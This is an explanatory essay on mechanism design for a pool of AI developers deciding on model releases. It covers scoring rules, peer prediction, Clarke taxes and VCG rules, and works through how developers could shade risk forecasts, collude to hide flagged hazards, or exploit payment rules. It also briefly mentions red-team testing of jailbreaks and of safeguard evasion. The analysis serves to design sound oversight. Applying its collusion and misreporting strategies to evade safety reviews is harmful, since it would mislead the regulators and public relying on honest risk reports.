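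Uncertainty about other members' reports can sometimes replace deliberate randomness. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows this for people who report simultaneously, under certain technical conditions. Each person must believe that every decision remains possible whatever they report. In the three-developer pool, averaging the reports doesn't meet this requirement, because any report above 15% guarantees a delay. Taking the median comes closer to meeting it, because no member can force the result alone.

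Forecasters don't always manipulate their reports when decisions aren't random. In most of the single-agent simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), software agents learned to report much the same way under a predictable decision rule as under a random one. But some learned to underreport selectively, and a developer's strategists would presumably look for chances to do so deliberately.

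### Shares in the right project

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, avoid random decisions by asking for less information. An expert recommends an action and predicts its result, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the expert would recommend whatever was easiest to predict, so they could choose a plan certain to fail over a promising but uncertain one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments avoid this problem only if they amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. Such payments can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and how much value to expect from it, but not about the whole range of possible outcomes.

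For a pool, the project is public welfare. Suppose a release brings the public $5 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion, so the break-even risk is 5%. At 6%, the release would cost the public an expected $1 billion. A would need a 40% share of the public's gains and losses to cancel its own $400 million gain. It would receive $2 billion after a safe release and owe $38 billion after a catastrophe, which equal the differences between its payments for lying and for telling the truth under the quadratic rule.

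Ordinary company shares have the wrong effect, because they tie an employee's wealth to A's profits. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that when there are several experts, nobody should be able to bet against the project. A rival that wins customers when A's release goes badly already has something close to such a bet.

### Collecting after a catastrophe

The $38 billion deters A only if A expects to pay it. After a catastrophe, A might be bankrupt, or there might be nobody left to collect. Forecasters who expect no payments after a catastrophe earn the most by reporting zero. A forecaster who believes the risk is 6%, sees an even chance that payments will still be made after a catastrophe, and has no other stake does best under the quadratic rule by reporting 3.1%. Depositing the money with a third party beforehand protects against bankruptcy, but it doesn't help if money would hardly matter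 after the disaster.

Delays in payment can distort forecasts in the other direction. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider events that could happen at any time, such as wars or volcanic eruptions. The forecaster is paid when the event happens or, if it never does, when the question closes. Someone who prefers money sooner will therefore overstate the event's probability. For example, if a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a serious incident, which would come soon if at all, and values a payment at the five-year deadline at half its face value, reporting 46% has the highest expected value for them.

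Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this bias in data from a forecasting tournament. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a highly ranked forecaster who openly admitted to it. Commenting on an antitrust question that probably couldn't resolve negatively for five years, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". A pool can avoid the problem by paying for every outcome on the same fixed date, preferably a near one.

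### Prizes and rankings

Giving a single prize to the most accurate developer would encourage developers to underreport risk, though it might seem cheaper. In every period without a catastrophe, the prize would go to whoever reported the lowest risk. If a developer believed the risk was 6% and its rival reported 4%, an honest report would win only if a catastrophe happened. By reporting 3%, the developer would expect to win 94% of the time, until the rival lowered its figure too.

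Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show that prizes generally encourage extreme forecasts. They cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled what his competitors would submit as well as who would win the games. They propose instead holding a lottery for each question, in which more accurate forecasters have better odds, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

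Forecasters in an ordinary contest may misreport their beliefs even when there are many questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a clear leader may moderate its forecasts to protect its lead. In one example with at least 32 questions, one forecaster knows that the likelier answer to each question has a 90% chance, and the other contestants know nothing. That forecaster does better by reporting 70% than by reporting 90%.

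A published ranking can act as a prize even if no money comes with it. A pool that pays for accuracy should therefore pay each forecaster for its own score and keep the ranking private.

### Asking about nearer events

Many of these problems shrink if the pool asks about an outcome that will be known soon, whatever the pool decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes forecasting proxies to avoid random decisions. For an AI pool, a proxy could be whether outside testers will get a model to complete more than 10 of 50 simulated attacks, or whether they will find a way around its biology safeguards within 30 days. If the tests take place before any release, the question will be settled even if the release is delayed.

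Such events also have probabilities nearer 50%, so a developer usually has to tell a larger lie to change the decision. Suppose A sees a 60% chance that its model will exceed the limit on simulated attacks, and has to report 40% to get the model released. The lie costs 0.04 of K under the quadratic rule, so setting K at $10 billion would deter it. That is a hundredth of the earlier figure, but still far too much to pay for a forecast.

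The pool should therefore wait for the test result and base its decision on that. The forecasts can help it choose which tests to run first, or which safeguards to prepare while testing continues. They can also show whether a developer understands its own model. If a developer's staff gave a successful attack a 5% chance and the testers succeed on the first day, the developer should explain why its forecast was so low.

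Developers must not control how the questions are settled. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) mentions employees who forecast a product's launch date and may be able to delay the launch. Similarly, a developer that forecasts few security incidents can make its forecast come true by investigating fewer of them. Outside testers should settle the questions where possible, using criteria the pool fixed in advance.

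No scoring rule can check in time the last step, from a test result to the chance of a real catastrophe.

### Whom the pool can usefully pay

Scoring works best for individual forecasters who have little at stake in the release. Suppose a launch would raise the value of an employee's shares by $20,000, and she could secure it by misstating her forecast by two percentage points. The quadratic score would need a scale of $50 million to offset that gain. For an employee without shares, a scale of $10,000 might be enough. Misstating a forecast by ten points would then cost her $100 on average, or $10,000 if she did it on 100 questions.

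An employee who owns no shares in her company is still not independent of it, because her manager can promote or dismiss her. The pool should pay her directly and hide her individual forecasts from her employer. It could also recruit forecasters from universities or testing organisations, though they would know less about an unreleased model.

The pool should score forecasts on questions that come up often, have measurable answers and individually have little commercial importance, such as monthly questions about test results, jailbreaks and monitoring failures. A developer's official estimate of the risk from its next flagship model doesn't meet these criteria, so the pool shouldn't rely on scores to make the developer report it honestly.

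### Checking the record

Frequent questions build up a record that can expose misreporting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events it gives a 10% chance happen. Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance to each of 200 unfavourable test results, and 36 of them occur. An honest and accurate forecaster would expect about 20, and 36 would very rarely occur by chance if the tests were independent. When events given a 10% chance happen 20% of the time, it takes about 67 questions on average to gather 20-to-1 evidence against the forecasts. Gathering evidence that strong about the risk of catastrophe in the running example took roughly 590 releases.

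Poor calibration may be due to incompetence. Shading is the likelier explanation if a developer underestimates bad results only just before its own launches.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If 20% of tests turn up a problem, a developer can report 20% every time and be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which tests to worry about. Its average squared error would be 0.16. A forecaster who could correctly sort the tests into two equal groups, with 5% and 35% chances of a problem, would lower the error to about 0.14. The pool should compare each developer's score with the score it would have received by always reporting the average rate.

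The pool should also record which questions never settle. If high-risk forecasts usually lead to delays, the calibration record will consist mostly of forecasts low enough to allow a release. B could then exaggerate the danger of every rival's model and still have an excellent record on the questions that do settle.

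## Scoring developers' reports against each other

When a release is delayed and nobody can observe what it would have done, a pool can still pay each developer based on how its report relates to the others' reports. Economists call this method peer prediction. The payments are due as soon as the reports are in, so nobody has to collect money after a disaster.

The simplest way to score reports against each other is to pay developers for agreeing, but this fails when hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of being real, and each developer's test flags it 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. A developer whose test flags the hazard should still think there is a 62% chance that another developer's test came out clean, so it will hide its flag if the pool pays for agreement.

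*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a method for avoiding this problem. The pool uses each report to predict another participant's report, then pays the reporter according to the accuracy of that prediction.

### The method step by step

Suppose the chance of a real hazard is 30%, and labs A and B run separate tests with the same accuracy as before.

1. The pool and the labs agree on these figures before testing. They imply that 38% of tests produce a flag (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2).
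2. A and B each run a test and report "flag" or "no flag" without seeing the other's report.
3. The pool works out what A's report implies about B's. A flag raises the chance of a real hazard to 63.2% (0.24/0.38), so B should have a flag with probability 0.632 × 0.8 + 0.368 × 0.2, or 0.579. A clean test lowers the chance of a hazard to 9.7%, and the probability that B has a flag to 0.258.
4. The pool opens B's report and pays A by the quadratic scoring rule, treating the probability from step 3 as A's forecast and B's report as the outcome (1 for a flag, 0 for no flag).
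5. The pool scores B against A in the same way.

The table gives A's score as a share of K, the payment scale.

| A's report | B reports a flag | B reports no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.823 | 0.665 |
| No flag | 0.450 | 0.933 |

If A expects B to be honest, its expected score after seeing a flag is 0.756 for reporting the flag and 0.653 for hiding it. After a clean test, its expected score is 0.809 for saying so and 0.706 for inventing a flag. Either lie lowers the expected score by 0.103, the square of the gap between 0.579 and 0.258. The same is true for B, so each lab does best by being honest if it expects the other to be honest. Neither lab has to do the arithmetic, provided it trusts the pool to do it correctly.

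Miller and colleagues note in their 2004 draft that larger payments can outweigh a participant's outside interests. If hiding a flag would secure A's $400 million release, K has to be $400 million divided by 0.103, or about $3.9 billion. Under the same scoring rule, K had to be $1 trillion when A shaded a forecast from 6% to 4%, because that lie moved A's forecast by only two percentage points, whereas hiding a flag moves the pool's prediction by 32.

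The saving disappears for rare hazards, because a flag is then more likely to be a false alarm and is weaker evidence of what B found. K has to be about $14 billion when the chance of a real hazard is 10%, and about $840 billion when it is 1%.

With three or more labs, the pool doesn't need its own money to reward the labs for their scores. Lab A can receive an amount equal to its own score and pay an amount equal to lab B's. B's score depends only on the reports from B and C, so A can't reduce what it owes by lying. Each lab's score is paid by one other lab in this way, so the payments among the labs add up to zero.

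The method also works only if the labs accept the pool's starting figures. Suppose A initially thought the hazard had only a 5% chance of being real. After seeing a flag, A expects B to have one with probability 0.304. That is closer to the pool's prediction for B when A reports "no flag" (0.258) than when A reports a flag (0.579), so A expects to earn more by reporting "no flag", even if it has no stake in the release. The draft's remedy is to let participants report their starting beliefs separately, preferably before they test. But AI developers disagree widely about how likely catastrophes are, and a developer with a release at stake would also have a reason to misreport its starting belief.

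### Being paid to stay silent

Honest reporting is one equilibrium, and both labs always reporting "no flag" is another. Each lab scores 0.933 when both always report "no flag", compared with an average of 0.789 when both are honest. With K at $3.9 billion, the pool would pay each lab about $560 million more if both hid every flag than if both reported honestly.

If B always reports "no flag", A scores 0.665 for reporting a flag and 0.933 for hiding it, a difference worth about $1.04 billion. A larger K makes this worse, because it raises the reward for hiding the flag as well as the penalty for lying when B is honest.

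If the labs pay each other, they can't all profit from the payments at once, as Miller and colleagues note. But staying silent is still an equilibrium, and labs with launches ready would still gain from the releases that silence secured.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find these equilibria in practice. In an online game, each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and then claimed to have one or the other. Their pay depended on other players' claims. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. The study had 1,988 people play 861 games, most lasting 20 rounds.

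In the first version, players earned $1.50 each if they all claimed M&M's every time, compared with an expected $0.91 if they were all honest. The share of games in which everyone had settled on claiming M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. At most about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. In two other versions, which removed the rewards for unanimous claims, very few games settled on an uninformative pattern of fixed claims, but none settled on honesty.

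When players received a flat $0.90 and played alone, two-thirds were honest throughout. They had nothing to gain from lying, whereas A has a $400 million release at stake, so flat pay wouldn't make A honest. But the experiment suggests that paying people based on how their reports compare with their peers' can lead some to lie who would otherwise be honest. The wider evidence is mixed, and *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites three studies in which participants did report truthfully.

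### Comparing reports on several models

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. Each lab tests several models, some of which other labs also test. A lab earns one point if it agrees with another lab about a model they both tested. It loses one point if its report on a second model matches the other lab's report on a third. The second comparison measures how often the two labs would agree by chance.

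With the figures above, honest labs agree about the same model 68% of the time and about unrelated models 53% of the time, so they score the difference, 0.15 points on average. Labs that always report "no flag" agree every time in both cases and score zero. No strategy scores higher than honesty, and the only other one that scores as high is for both labs to always report the opposite of what they find.

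*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Suppose labs grade hazards as absent, minor or serious. A lab that finds a serious hazard may expect its peer to have found a minor one, so paying only for exact matches could encourage it to report the hazard as minor. The extended method also counts two different grades as agreeing if one makes the other more likely.

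Whoever runs the pool has to know which grades go together in this way, or estimate it from a large number of reports. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), this is enough to make honesty strictly best when no two grades have the same pattern of agreement with the others. If "minor" and "serious" have the same pattern, a lab loses nothing by calling a serious hazard minor.

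Both methods assume that the tasks look alike beforehand and that participants care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude cases such as a reviewer misreporting a restaurant's quality to send it more business. A developer whose launch depends on the assessment has much the same incentive to misreport.

Labs can also tell a flagship model from a routine one, so two labs could report honestly on routine models and agree to stay silent about the flagship. Their reports on the flagship would then always match, while their chance agreement on routine models would stay at 53%. Their average score for the flagship comparison would roughly triple, from 0.15 to 0.47, so the pool would reward them for misreporting on the model that matters most.

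### Asking developers to predict each other

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the pool to know any of the starting figures. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how often the others will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than participants predicted, and participants earn a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

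Suppose a large number of labs test for the same hazard. Those that see a flag predict that 57.9% of labs will report one, and the rest predict 25.8%. If the hazard is real, 80% of labs report a flag but the average prediction is only 51%, so "flag" scores well because it is more common than predicted. If the hazard isn't real, "flag" scores badly, because only 20% report one against an average prediction of 32%. A lab that saw a flag thinks the hazard is probably real, so it expects a higher score if it reports the flag.

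Prelec's original Bayesian truth serum needs a very large number of participants to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, but later versions can work with three. Gao, Mao and colleagues recount some encouraging evidence from an anonymous survey of psychologists, more of whom admitted to questionable research practices when the survey used the serum. But a confession would stop A's release, a much greater risk than the anonymous psychologists took.

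In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster submits only a prediction. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide good forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and be accurate, each person's best prediction of that group's forecast is their own best estimate of the truth.

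In a randomised test, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities that would soon be known, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some were told they would be scored against the outcome, and others that they would be scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat a group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, scoring against the outcome did slightly better. The researchers then had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, a question that no later count of deaths could settle.

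*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends scoring forecasts against each other for risks to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its 2022 tournament on such risks to predict other participants' forecasts as well as give their own. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organiser's choice of panel therefore partly determines the result, since forecasters paid to match the experts would report about eight times as much risk as those paid to match the superforecasters, whatever their own beliefs.

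Reciprocal scoring has a worse problem in a pool meant to collect private information. If A's testers put the risk at 6% but expect a panel that hasn't seen their tests to say 3%, they expect to score best by reporting 3%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other team probably has the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But larger teams don't help with A's unpublished test logs, because nobody on another team can find them.

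### Checking a few reports instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that peer prediction has a more general flaw, because participants can coordinate on any shared signal that takes little effort to observe. Students who grade each other's essays could base their marks on length. Labs could flag every model with an even serial number. They would then always agree about the same model and agree about different models half the time, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they would earn 0.5 points instead of 0.15, and they would save the cost of testing.

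A scheme that only compares reports with each other, without information about how honest findings should be distributed, can't distinguish such a signal from a real finding. The paper proves that no scheme of this kind can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium.

Its alternative is to have a trusted evaluator examine a random sample of the items. Participants earn a score for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and a flat payment for the rest. Honesty is then each participant's best choice, whatever the others do. An earlier study used a similar system to grade students' work in a large class over three years.

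Checks are less effective when combined with peer prediction. Suppose the evaluator's test is as accurate as the labs', A has no stake in the release, and B always reports "no flag". If the pool pays A by peer prediction whenever it doesn't check, A will report a flag only if the chance of a check is above 72%. If it pays a flat amount instead, any chance of a check gives A a reason to be honest. The threshold is higher with peer prediction because those payments reward A for reporting "no flag", and most of the checks are needed to offset that reward.

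This comparison counts only the number of checks, because the paper assumes that the size of the rewards doesn't matter to the designer. That is reasonable for grades or points but not for a $400 million stake. If the pool checked 20% of reports, K would have to be five times as large as before, or about $19 billion. If an auditor can read A's own test log, that is a much stronger check than a second test, because the log shows whether A saw a flag.

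### Labs that talk to each other

Frontier developers are especially poorly suited to peer prediction because there are few of them, they exchange staff and safety findings, and they know which launches are coming. Comparing each developer with a randomly chosen peer does little to disrupt collusion when there are only two peers to choose from.

Labs can have an incentive to misreport even without colluding. If A hears that B's test was clean, it knows that reporting its own flag will cost it about $1.04 billion in peer payments. A can therefore lose money by disclosing a danger that only A has found. If A instead expects B to report a flag whatever B finds, A earns about $1.45 billion more by reporting one too, even if its own test was clean, and that gain is more than its release is worth.

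Shared methods cause a similar problem. If A and B use the same benchmark, their results will match even when the benchmark is wrong. Suppose A also runs a better test of its own, which contradicts the benchmark. The benchmark is still A's best predictor of B's report, so A earns the most by reporting the benchmark result and ignoring its better evidence.

Commercial stakes also make it easier for developers to settle on reporting "no flag". Those with launches ready already know that they all want to do so, whereas players in the sweets game had to discover which false claim the others would make.

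A pool could still use peer prediction to pay outside graders who have no stake in the releases. For example, it could ask them to read hundreds of similar transcripts and judge whether the model gave dangerous help in each. It should hide the developers' names, assign the transcripts at random and keep the graders from conferring. If it can afford a trusted expert to re-read some of the transcripts, it should pay graders for matching the expert on those and a flat rate for the rest.

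## Charging developers for changing a release decision

A pool can ask each developer how much money it would gain or lose from a release, instead of asking how risky the release is. The pool adds up the answers and lets the release go ahead if the total is positive. A developer whose report changes the decision pays the amount that the others lose as a result. Economists call this charge a Clarke tax, after Edward Clarke, who proposed it in 1971. Unlike a scoring rule, the tax is due immediately and doesn't require the pool to know the developers' stakes beforehand.

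In the running example, honest reports lead to these charges, in millions of dollars:

| Developer | Reported value of release | Total of the others' reports | Decision without this developer | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +400 | −350 | Delay | 350 |
| B | −150 | +200 | Release | 0 |
| C | −200 | +250 | Release | 0 |

The three reports add up to +$50 million, so the release goes ahead. Without A, the pool would have chosen to delay, so A pays the $350 million that the release costs B and C, and still gains $50 million overall. B and C pay nothing, because the pool would reach the same decision without either of them.

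### Why honesty is the best choice

Suppose a release is worth v to a developer, and the other developers' reports add up to W. The table shows what the developer ends up with after any charge.

| | If the pool releases | If the pool delays | Advantage of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others favour delay (W below zero) | v + W | 0 | v + W |
| Others favour release (W above zero) | v | −W | v + W |

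When the others favour delay, W is negative and the developer has to pay −W to get a release. When they favour release, it has to pay W to get a delay. In both cases it prefers release exactly when v + W is above zero. The pool releases when the developer's report plus W is above zero, so reporting v always gets the developer the decision it prefers. The size of the charge depends only on the others' reports, so the developer can't reduce it by lying. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others report.

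If B exaggerates its loss from $150 million to $210 million, for example, the total falls to −$10 million and B gets its delay, but it pays $200 million to avoid a loss of $150 million. (C becomes pivotal as well, and pays $190 million to avoid a loss of $200 million.) Exaggeration doesn't help A either. If A claimed that the release was worth $4 billion, it would still pay $350 million for the same release.

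Clarke's rule is one of the VCG rules, named after William Vickrey, Clarke and Theodore Groves. Under each of these rules, a developer receives the total value that the others get from the decision, minus an amount that the developer's own report can't affect. This payment makes the developer want whatever is best for the whole group. Clarke's rule subtracts the most value that the others could have had without the developer, so the pool never has to pay anyone.

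### How rivals can exploit the rule

The proof assumes that B doesn't care how much A pays, but a competitor might. If B claims a loss of $190 million, the release still goes ahead and B still pays nothing, while A's charge rises from $350 million to $390 million. To do this safely, B would need to know roughly what the others reported, since a claim above $200 million would cause a delay and cost B $200 million.

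Two developers can defeat the rule together. If B and C each claim a loss of $500 million, the total is −$600 million and the pool delays the release. Removing either one's report would still leave the total at −$100 million, so neither is pivotal and neither pays. These reports are an equilibrium, because B and C get the result they want for free and A would have to pay $1 billion to reverse it. But B and C have to trust each other. If B went back to its honest report, the delay would stand and B would still owe nothing, but C would owe $250 million.

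A needs only one ally to do the same. Suppose a cloud provider with no stake in the release joins the pool and claims that the release is worth $400 million to it. The total is then +$450 million. Removing either A's claim or the cloud provider's alone would leave +$50 million, so neither claim changes the decision and A pays nothing for its release. A pool that used this rule would have to be strict about who could join.

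Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many rules that make honesty a dominant strategy also have equilibria that lead to the wrong decision, though participants may not find these equilibria without help. In *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited*, Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011) had groups use Clarke's rule to choose among alternatives, some of which set two subgroups against each other. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude, but there was little collusion until members of a subgroup could talk to each other. B and C can talk to each other, so they could agree on their claims in one phone call.

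### Harm to people outside the pool

The rule counts only the gains and losses of those who submit reports. On the earlier figures, the release would bring the public $5 billion in benefits and a 6% risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected net loss of $1 billion. The developers would still approve the release, because it is worth $50 million to the three of them together. Under the earlier 5% limit, their honest risk estimates would have delayed it.

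The rule also counts profits that one developer takes from another. If A's model were completely safe and earned A $300 million by winning customers who had been worth $350 million to B and C, the pool would delay it. The rule would give no weight to the customers' preference for A's model. Competition authorities would probably object to rivals blocking a product for this reason.

One remedy is to have a representative of the public submit a report too. If the representative reports −$1 billion, the total is −$950 million and the release doesn't go ahead. Under Clarke's rule the public would owe $50 million, because it overturned a decision worth $50 million to the developers.

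It isn't obvious who should fill the seat. A government agency has legal authority, but its officials wouldn't pay the charge themselves, so it gives them little reason to be honest. An official who expects more blame for a catastrophe than for a delay may overstate the harm. A government that wants its own country's companies to win may understate it. A randomly chosen panel of citizens would have fewer career interests at stake but would depend heavily on whoever briefed it. Neither would clearly represent people in other countries, who would also suffer in a catastrophe.

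The representative would have a lot of discretion. If they put the cost of a catastrophe at $50 billion instead of $100 billion, the public's expected loss of $1 billion would become an expected gain of $2 billion. At the higher figure, each percentage point of risk costs the public $1 billion in expectation, far more than any developer's stake, so the decision would depend mostly on the risk estimate. The representative would have to get much of the evidence for that estimate from A.

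### When one developer's evidence affects everyone

Suppose the public's representative relies on A's risk estimate. If A reports 3.9% instead of its honest estimate of 6%, the representative concludes that the release is worth $1.1 billion to the public. The other reports then add up to +$750 million, so the release would go ahead even without A's reported stake, and A pays nothing. If A had reported 6%, it would have had to accept a delay. The lie is worth $400 million to A, even though A reported its own stake truthfully.

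The proof of honesty fails here because it treats W as fixed, and A can now change W by what it reports about the risk. Economists call values interdependent when one participant's information affects what a decision is worth to the others. Developers' values can be interdependent too, for instance if A's logs show that an accident would do more damage to C's business than C had realised.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that no system of payments can solve this problem in general. The table shows why, using two models that A might have built. As before, a catastrophe would cost A $5 billion. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

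| | Riskier model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 6% | 4% |
| A's commercial gain | 700 | 600 |
| A's expected loss from a catastrophe | 300 | 200 |
| Value of release to A | +400 | +400 |
| Value to B and C | −350 | −350 |
| Value to the public | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Total | −950 | +1,050 |

The pool should delay the riskier model and release the safer one. But release is worth $400 million to A in both cases, so any offer that appeals to A in one case appeals to it equally in the other. A charge of $400 million would remove A's reason to lie, but the pool could set that charge only if it knew exactly how much release was worth to A. A has two private facts, its commercial gain and the risk, and a single charge can't get it to reveal both. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the right decision remains unachievable even if one participant's information has only a tiny effect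 on the others. The mistakes would presumably cost little in that case, but here they cost about $1 billion.

Charging A works better if A has only one private fact. If the pool knows that A's commercial gain is $700 million, and only A has information about the risk, the pool can sell A the right to release for $445 million. At a 5.1% risk, release is worth about $445 million to A and about zero to everyone combined, so A will pay if it believes the risk is lower and decline if it believes the risk is higher. However, the scheme is sensitive to errors about A's commercial gain. If the gain were really $750 million, A would pay at any risk up to 6.1%.

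It also requires A's own value and the total value to rise or fall together when the risk changes. They may not, because a more capable model can be both more dangerous and easier to sell. The developers most willing to pay for a release would then have the most dangerous models.

The impossibility result assumes that each participant's information is independent of the others'. Developers' test results are related, which makes peer prediction possible. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspected that related information would allow some exceptions, but the known schemes that relied on it could require arbitrarily large payments when the relationship was weak.

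*Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) studies decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to build a bridge or a library. It finds that in some cases, no rule that guarantees honesty does better than choosing a project at random. If the organisers can exclude some people from using a project, as with a swimming pool, a rule that guarantees honesty can secure at least a quarter of the greatest possible benefit, under certain conditions on how people's information combines. The paper covers benefits and not harms, so it applies to AI releases only by analogy. Although a developer can exclude customers from using an AI model, nobody can exclude the public from a catastrophe it causes.

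### Settling up after the outcome

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed how to avoid the impossibility result if participants can observe what the decision turned out to be worth to them. The pool decides using the first round of reports. After the outcome is known, each participant reports its actual gain or loss, and the pool uses these second reports to calculate the payments.

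Under this scheme, A receives whatever the others gained from its release, or pays whatever they lost. If there is no catastrophe, A receives $4.65 billion, which is the others' net gain after B and C lose $350 million. If there is a catastrophe, A owes $95.35 billion. At a 6% risk, A expects to lose $1.35 billion on these payments, which is more than its $400 million gain, so it prefers a delay. A no longer benefits from lying about the evidence, because the payments depend on the actual outcome. The pool could subtract a fixed fee to avoid giving A billions after every safe release.

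Unlike a scoring rule, Mezzetti's scheme doesn't require anyone to know what a delayed release would have done, because the payments depend only on the results of the decision the pool actually made. But A can't pay $95 billion, so collecting after a catastrophe is as much of a problem as it is with scoring rules. B's payment also doesn't depend on its own second report, so B loses nothing by overstating its losses to increase A's bill.

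The developers might also refuse to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of a buyer and a seller for whom Mezzetti's scheme produces honest reports and the right decision but never guarantees that both will want to join. A pool could more realistically try the scheme on a limited trial of a model, where the possible harm is small and the costs, such as cleaning up after security breaches, are known within a few months.

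### Where the money goes

The $350 million that A pays under Clarke's rule can't go to B and C. If it did, B could claim a loss of $190 million instead of $150 million and share in the extra $40 million that A would have to pay. The money also shouldn't go to a safety research fund that gives grants to the pool's members, because they would expect to get some of it back. The safest recipient is a body with no influence over the reports, such as a national treasury.

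Because the money leaves the pool, the members can end up worse off as a group. The release is worth $50 million to them before the charge but costs them $300 million after it, so together they would have done better with a delay. A pays $350 million for a release that it could have had for free outside the pool, while B and C get no compensation for their losses. A seems to have little reason to join unless the law requires it. Other VCG rules don't easily solve this problem, since Jehiel and Moldovanu note that such rules can't generally balance their budgets while leaving every participant willing to join.

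The rule also favours developers with plenty of cash. Suppose a start-up's release is worth $400 million to it and would cost its rivals $350 million, but the start-up has only $100 million. If the pool rejects reports above what a developer can pay, the start-up can't get its release. If the pool accepts any report and collects later, a developer close to bankruptcy can claim that its release is worth $5 billion, knowing that it will never pay the full charge. The pool could require a deposit before it opens the reports, but then a start-up would need investors to lend it hundreds of millions of dollars for a launch that might not happen.

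### Whether people report honestly in practice

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac ran early experiments with Clarke's rule, reported in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (2000). They found that people misreported their values far more than expected, could not explain why, and did not think the rule deserved further practical consideration.

Mori and Kawagoe (2001) argued that participants misreported because, in any particular situation, some false reports do just as well as the truth. In the pool, for example, B pays nothing and gets the same decision whether it reports a loss of $150 million or $140 million. This makes it hard for participants to see that only the truthful report is best in every situation. Many more participants were honest when they had detailed tables showing what they would earn from each combination of reports.

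*The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) summarises these results and reports a new experiment, in which pairs of students saw the tables without an explanation of the rule.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues, groups of 5 or 10 | The rule | Under 10% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | The rule | 16% |
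| Mori and Kawagoe | The rule and payoff tables | 47% |
| Homma and colleagues, student with the lower value | Payoff tables | 18% |
| Homma and colleagues, student with the higher value | Payoff tables | 40% |

The students in the last experiment did better than these figures suggest. They had to report whole numbers, so each had a second report that always earned them as much as the truth. If both reports are counted, 74% of the lower-value students' reports and 82% of the higher-value students' reports were the best available. The lower-value students most often reported 8, although the project was worth 9 to them. Reporting 8 cost them nothing but raised their partner's tax by one unit, much as B can raise A's charge at no cost to itself.

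The pairs made the right decision in at least 93% of rounds. Under a simpler rule, in which each student offered a contribution and the project went ahead if the offers covered its cost, they did so in 79%. But they kept more of their money under the simpler rule, because nobody paid a tax. The published version of the study, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, based its main comparison on students who had received an explanation of each rule instead of tables. It found no significant difference in how often the two rules led to the right decision.

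Other results are more encouraging. Homma and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Paul Healy in which a VCG rule was the most efficient of five methods of paying for a public good. In an earlier version of the study with pairs, Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) found that students who couldn't see each other's values played the best strategies about as often as those who could. *Secure Implementation Experiments* compared two rules in the Groves family and found that people chose their dominant strategy significantly more often under the one with no bad equilibria than under Clarke's rule.

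Confusion is probably a smaller problem for AI developers than for students, since a company with $400 million at stake can hire an economist. But access to that advice makes collusion a bigger problem, because B and C could also learn why they should both claim −$500 million.

VCG rules work in business. Facebook has used one to allocate advertising space, where an advertiser usually knows what a slot is worth to it and the losers don't get the slot. A pool makes a few decisions like this. Suppose three developers want the same week with an outside evaluator, which is worth $3 million to the first, $2 million to the second and $1 million to the third. The first gets the week and pays $2 million, which is what the week is worth to the second, the developer that would otherwise have had it.

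## Auditing what developers report

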